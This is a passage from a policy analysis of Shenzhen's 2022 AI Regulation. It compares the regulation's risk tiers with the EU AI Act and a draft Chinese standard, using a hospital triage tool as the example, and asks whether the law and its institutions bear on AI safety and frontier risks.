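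Article 71 applies to every risk tier. It requires providers to explain their algorithms in a way the public can understand when the algorithms are used in public decision-making or in commercial fields that involve the public interest. It is unclear whether this covers software that ranks patients in a public hospital, because the ranking may not count as a public decision and the hospital may not count as a commercial field. A private hospital fits the commercial category more easily, though it would be odd to treat the two kinds of hospital differently. If the duty does apply, it requires a general explanation of the algorithm. The article gives patients no express right to learn why the software ranked them low.

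Article 72 is the clearest of the four. It covers organisations that research or apply AI, so both the developer and the hospital must review the tool against ethical norms and assess its possible effects on patients' rights and public safety. Neither has to file the assessment, and the article doesn't specify a method or how often to repeat it.

If the tool injures a patient, the ban on products that harm health applies, and the penalty clause leads to the Civil Code, which already lets patients claim compensation from the maker of a defective medical device or from the hospital. If nobody is hurt but the hospital never did the assessment, it is hard to find a penalty.

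### The same tool under European and national rules

The hospital would find answers to some of its questions in the EU's AI Act, and to some in a draft Chinese national standard. The European column applies if the developer sells the tool to a hospital in the EU.

| Question | Shenzhen's Regulation | EU AI Act | Draft national standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What level is the tool? | Probably high, but no definition | High | One of five, by likelihood and severity of harm |
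| Who works out the level? | Not stated | The developer, from the Act's criteria | The developer or operator |
| What has to happen before use? | If high-risk, an assessment by someone | Risk management, technical documents and a conformity assessment | Grading |
| What is the penalty? | None specific to the tiers | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | None of its own |

*Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases* describes two routes to high-risk status in the EU. One covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, that need an outside body's assessment. The other covers listed uses in eight areas, including access to essential services. Emergency triage can qualify by both routes, because the Act's list names "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". A tool that only sends outpatients to the right clinic is not on that part of the list, so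 its status would depend mainly on whether it is a medical device. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* notes that duties continue after a high-risk system reaches the market. Shenzhen promises tracking at that stage only for the lower tiers.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies the duties for listed uses from 2 August 2026 and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The outcome of that proposal determines whether a European hospital can already demand compliance for a triage tool.

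The draft Chinese standard is newer than either law. The secretariat of the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued it on 15 July 2026, as Mok (2026) records in *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*. According to China Briefing, the developer or operator first classifies an application by its setting, its task and how capable and autonomous it is. For the triage tool, the setting is healthcare and the task is decision support. The developer or operator then judges how likely and how severe each harm would be, which gives one of five levels: low, general, relatively serious, major or extraordinarily major. The strictest applicable level decides the overall result, so a few dangerous errors could outweigh many harmless ones.

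This method is far more usable than anything in Article 66, but so far its levels carry no duties. China Briefing expects that the standard could lead to stricter filing or licensing at the higher levels. Such standards are usually voluntary, but regulators often use them as a benchmark. Wang and colleagues point out that following one can bring a presumption of compliance or help a company in court. In July 2026, TC260 invited participants to draft a separate document for healthcare, which may eventually give the hospital more guidance than the general method does.

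The draft may change before then. China Briefing gives 13 September 2027 as the deadline for comments and notes that the comment period is unusually long. The same date in 2026 is exactly 60 days after publication, so the year may be an error and the consultation may already have closed. Shenzhen could adopt the national method in its implementing measures, but it would then have to decide which of the five levels count as high-risk under Article 66 and which as low-risk under Article 44.

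## Whether the regulation had any bearing on AI safety

Analysts of Chinese AI policy use "safety" for different harms. In the note that opens its translation, CSET highlights the Regulation's ethical guidelines, which are meant to keep AI systems from aiding discrimination or invading privacy. Concordia AI's 2024 survey, *The State of AI Safety in China*, is about frontier AI risks, meaning severe harms from the most capable models, such as loss of human control or help with biological weapons. It also covers narrower systems with dangerous abilities, such as models for bioengineering. It leaves out autonomous weapons and, for the most part, the protection of models and data centres against intruders.

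The Regulation clearly deals with safety if safety includes privacy, discrimination and consumer harm. Article 72 bans discrimination and invasion of privacy, and it forbids developers to use what they know about customers' habits and finances to overcharge them. The practical gain was probably small, because China's Personal Information Protection Law had banned unreasonable price differences in automated decisions since November 2021.

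The Regulation's relevance to frontier AI risks is much less clear, because it doesn't name any. To defend its relevance, one would have to argue that it created institutions and duties that could later apply to more dangerous models.

### Institutions that could apply to dangerous models

Under Article 65, the city government is to set up an AI ethics committee to draft norms on ethics and safety/security, study how data and algorithms affect information rights, social ethics and jobs, and publish guidelines and examples of good company practice. The committee is also to assess and supervise how AI companies in the city apply the norms. This last task matters most for frontier risks, because a body that already supervises companies could extend that work to more dangerous models as they appear.

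But the article gives the committee no express power to demand documents, fine a company or stop a release. The industry bureau handles its daily work, so officials would be judging companies whose growth they have to promote. Observers at the time had modest expectations. China Briefing read the committee in the 2021 draft as a response to worries about privacy and data, and the South China Morning Post reported in 2022 that the committee would draw up safety guidelines.

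The testing platforms in Article 36 look more technical. The city is to promote them to check whether AI products work, how reliable they are, and what safety/security and ethical risks they carry. Frontier developers need testing capacity too. Concordia AI reported that by 2024 the Shanghai AI Laboratory had a benchmark with questions on biological and chemical harms, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation, and that a Tianjin University group had one that tested language models for power-seeking.

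A Shenzhen platform could run tests like these, but Article 36 doesn't call for them, and no developer has to use a platform. The article is in the chapter on industrial infrastructure. The article's second paragraph gives priority to smart devices, 5G, vehicles and high-end equipment, and is meant to make certification cheaper. The platforms are mainly a service for manufacturers who need a certificate.

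The duty in Article 72 to assess possible harms comes closest to a safety rule. The assessment has to cover threats to public safety, which would include a model that could help someone make a pathogen, even if the drafters had other risks in mind. Because the duty falls on researchers as well as sellers, it could apply before a model is released. But it gives a frontier developer no guidance on which capabilities to test, what result is too dangerous, or how to respond to one. Nobody has to file the assessment, so officials would learn of a bad result only if the developer chose to tell them.

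Two less prominent articles could also help. Article 67 directs the city's science and technology department to run "social experiments" on how AI changes people's behaviour, incomes and psychology. Article 69 requires companies to train their AI staff on ethical and security risks. It also encourages them to prevent such risks by technical means, including what CSET translates as "technological confrontation". That term might cover adversarial testing, in which developers attack their own systems to find weaknesses.

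Concordia AI lists seven kinds of local measure that bear on frontier safety: alignment (making models act on human values and intentions), early warning of disasters, international cooperation, supervision before deployment, ethics rules, safety or security testing, and watermarking. The Regulation includes some form of four: ethics rules, testing, cooperation with foreign standards bodies and, for high-risk uses, assessment in advance. It has nothing on alignment, disaster warnings or watermarks. Four out of seven is respectable for 2022, but the categories are loose. A city could have all four and never examine a large model, and Shenzhen's advance assessment depends on risk tiers whose details the city left for later.

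Shenzhen wrote the terms "high," "medium" and "low" risk into law early, but nobody has shown that later users, such as Guangdong, took them from Shenzhen.

### A risk that disappeared from the draft

The draft that the city's legislature published in July 2021 came closer to naming a frontier risk than the adopted law did. It required anyone who researched or applied AI to evaluate five kinds of risk, according to DataGuidance's *Shenzhen* (2021), a short notice from a service that tracks privacy law. The table compares these risks with the nearest provisions in the adopted law.

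| Risk in the 2021 draft | Nearest provision in the adopted Regulation |
|---|---|
| AI's behaviour and influence go beyond the "predetermined, understood, and controllable range" | No duty; "secure and controllable" is a principle in Articles 4 and 63 |
| Unreasonable use, including abuse and misuse | Ban on prohibited uses of deep synthesis, the technology behind deepfakes (Article 72) |
| Harm to citizens' basic rights, including person, property and privacy | Bans on invading privacy and harming health; assessment of effects on individual rights (Article 72) |
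| Unfair judgements about particular groups | Ban on discrimination (Article 72) |
| Damage to social trust and social values | Ethics committee studies effects on social ethics (Article 65) |

Four of the five risks have a recognisable counterpart, but the one about control does not. "Secure and controllable" remains as a principle, but it doesn't oblige developers to assess anything. The Chinese word for "controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) also has another common use in technology policy. Shenzhen's 2025 AI plan, for example, applies it to computing systems built on Chinese hardware and software.

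The change may mean less than it seems to, because the draft's wording would fit a delivery robot that behaves unpredictably as well as a model more capable than its makers. DataGuidance gives only an English summary, whose exact terms may not match the Chinese. Under the adopted law, a developer could still treat loss of control as a threat to public safety and assess it under Article 72, but the draft would have explicitly required that assessment.

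In the official explanation, city officials give no reason for the change. One guess is that they thought a list of risks was unnecessary once an ethics committee was going to write the norms. Another is that companies objected during the public comment period.

The list probably came from a national document. In January 2021 the standards committee TC260 issued guidelines on preventing AI's "ethical security risks". SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says these risks include blurred boundaries of responsibility and harm to social values, individual rights and fairness. Shenzhen's officials cite the guidelines in the official explanation, but only as a reference for the definition of AI.

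Government researchers still sort AI's ethical risks into five classes close to the draft's. In *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025), the China Center for Information Industry Development, a research institute under the industry ministry, lists infringement of rights, discrimination, social harm, responsibility and loss of control. If Shenzhen's drafters copied a standard list, the mention of control is weaker evidence of local concern about powerful AI.

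### National control of large models

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, four weeks after the Regulation took effect. The main Chinese rules for such models are national. Under them, developers who offer generative AI to the public go through a security review and register with the government. Concordia AI counted at least 117 generative AI products and over 900 deep synthesis algorithms registered between August 2023 and spring 2024.

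The national system doesn't focus on frontier risks either. In February 2024 TC260 finalised China's first national standard on generative AI security. It mentions deception, self-replication and the use of AI for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, but contains no concrete measures against them. Its detailed tests are about content. For example, a developer must check at least 4,000 samples of training data and find 96% of them acceptable.

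In a December 2025 overview of its translations of such standards, CSET links the standards to leaders' concern that AI will produce material the Communist Party finds objectionable. It adds that companies rushing to release new models may not follow the standards closely. Even so, officials can hold up a public chatbot at registration, an opportunity the Regulation doesn't clearly give them.

The Regulation might be more useful for robots. In November 2026 GreatWall, a general-purpose model for robots from X Square Robot, completed Guangdong's registration for generative AI services. It was the first model of its type to register in the Greater Bay Area, which includes Hong Kong, Macau and nearby mainland cities such as Shenzhen, according to Southcn's *大湾区首家通用具身智能大模型完成备案* (2026). Tests of training text are a poor way to find out whether a robot will injure someone. The Regulation's assessment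 of risks to public safety and its ban on products that harm health suit robots better, but Shenzhen would first have to turn the duty to assess into a procedure.

National authorities have since paid more attention to AI safety, including frontier risks. The new AI article in the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, as Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025) had announced. In September 2026, headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter covered the national AI regulator's warnings about loss of control and AI in biology, and the third version of TC260's AI safety governance framework. Its October headlines on company safety measures named ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, none of them based in Shenzhen. TC260 was working on AI risks before Shenzhen adopted its law and has continued since, so the law is not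 needed to explain the national interest in loss of control.

### What followed in Shenzhen

Three web searches found no sign that the city had set up the ethics committee or that the committee had published anything. Three searches are too few to conclude that the committee doesn't exist.

In July 2026 the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) held a seminar on technology for good in Qianhai, Shenzhen. The topics included algorithmic fairness and ethics review, and participants released a "Shenzhen Initiative" on technology for good. Zheng Xutong's (郑栩彤, 2026) report in the business news outlet Yicai, *APEC技术向善研讨会在深举办，热议AI伦理问题解决之道*, does not mention a municipal ethics committee. This is a little more evidence that the committee was not active, since an active one would have had an obvious role at the seminar, though the journalist could easily have left it out.

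National ethics rules have caught up with Article 65. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* reports that on 3 April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued trial measures for the ethics review of AI research and technology. The measures build on a system in which institutions are mainly responsible for reviewing their own work.

In May the ministry began a pilot in provinces that have national zones for AI innovation and application. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence among the risks that prompted it. Shenzhen has such a zone, so Guangdong should be taking part. Article 65 requires the city to create its committee in accordance with national rules on AI governance, and officials may have preferred to wait for those rules. If so, the Regulation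 gave Shenzhen little head start.

The city's later AI policy shows its priorities more clearly. On 3 March 2025 the industry bureau released an action plan for 2025 and 2026, which the technology news site Laoyaoba reposted. The plan's targets for 2026 are more than 3,000 AI companies, over ten of them "unicorns" (private companies worth at least US$1 billion), and industry growth of more than 20% a year. Its 18 items cover robots, computing power, data, talent and investment.

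Safety takes up very little of the plan. The ninth item, on research into large models, includes making them more trustworthy and reliable. The eighteenth, on trade fairs, competitions and industry exchanges, ends with a promise to guide companies through registering large models and to encourage awareness of compliance. The plan also calls for an AI emergency response system, which would use AI to handle emergencies in the city rather than prepare for emergencies caused by AI.

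The plan doesn't mention the Regulation, the ethics committee or the risk tiers for AI applications. On compliance, the bureau offers help with registration. The bureau that wrote the plan would also run the committee's daily work, so the omissions are the clearest evidence that the Regulation has had little influence on how Shenzhen handles large models.

One district, Longgang, did create a new body, an AI and robotics administration, in March 2025. Shenzhen Government Online calls it a regulatory body and the first of its kind in China. The district's Party secretary, Yu Xiquan, describes its purpose as one-stop coordination, from industrial planning and investment services to "safety management", and most of those tasks are about helping companies.

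The local section of Concordia AI's 2024 survey doesn't mention the Regulation. This is weak evidence that the Regulation had no effect on frontier safety, since Concordia AI would be more likely than most English-language analysts to notice one, but the survey concentrates on newer policies. Shenzhen's science association was one of two bodies that commissioned Concordia AI to edit a report on generative AI safety, published in January 2024. This tie is a reason for caution about any praise Concordia AI gives Shenzhen, but it also makes it less likely that Concordia AI left out the Regulation because it didn't know the city.

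Safety research in Shenzhen is also limited. Concordia AI identified 11 leading Chinese research groups in frontier AI safety, mainly in Beijing and Shanghai. But a Shenzhen institute, the International Digital Economy Academy, worked with Microsoft Research Asia on a method that gives a language model relevant safety guidelines along with each request. The city's 2025 plan encourages the academy to continue its AI research but doesn't mention safety in that context.

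None of these analyses names a Shenzhen developer that changed how it builds or tests models because of the Regulation. Such a change would be hard for outsiders to see because companies' internal ethics and governance practices are largely a black box, according to Concordia AI. Concordia AI does see a growing understanding of frontier risks in a report by Tencent, the city's best-known AI developer. But Tencent offers its models across China and must satisfy national regulators, so even a visible change in its practice would be hard to attribute to a city law.
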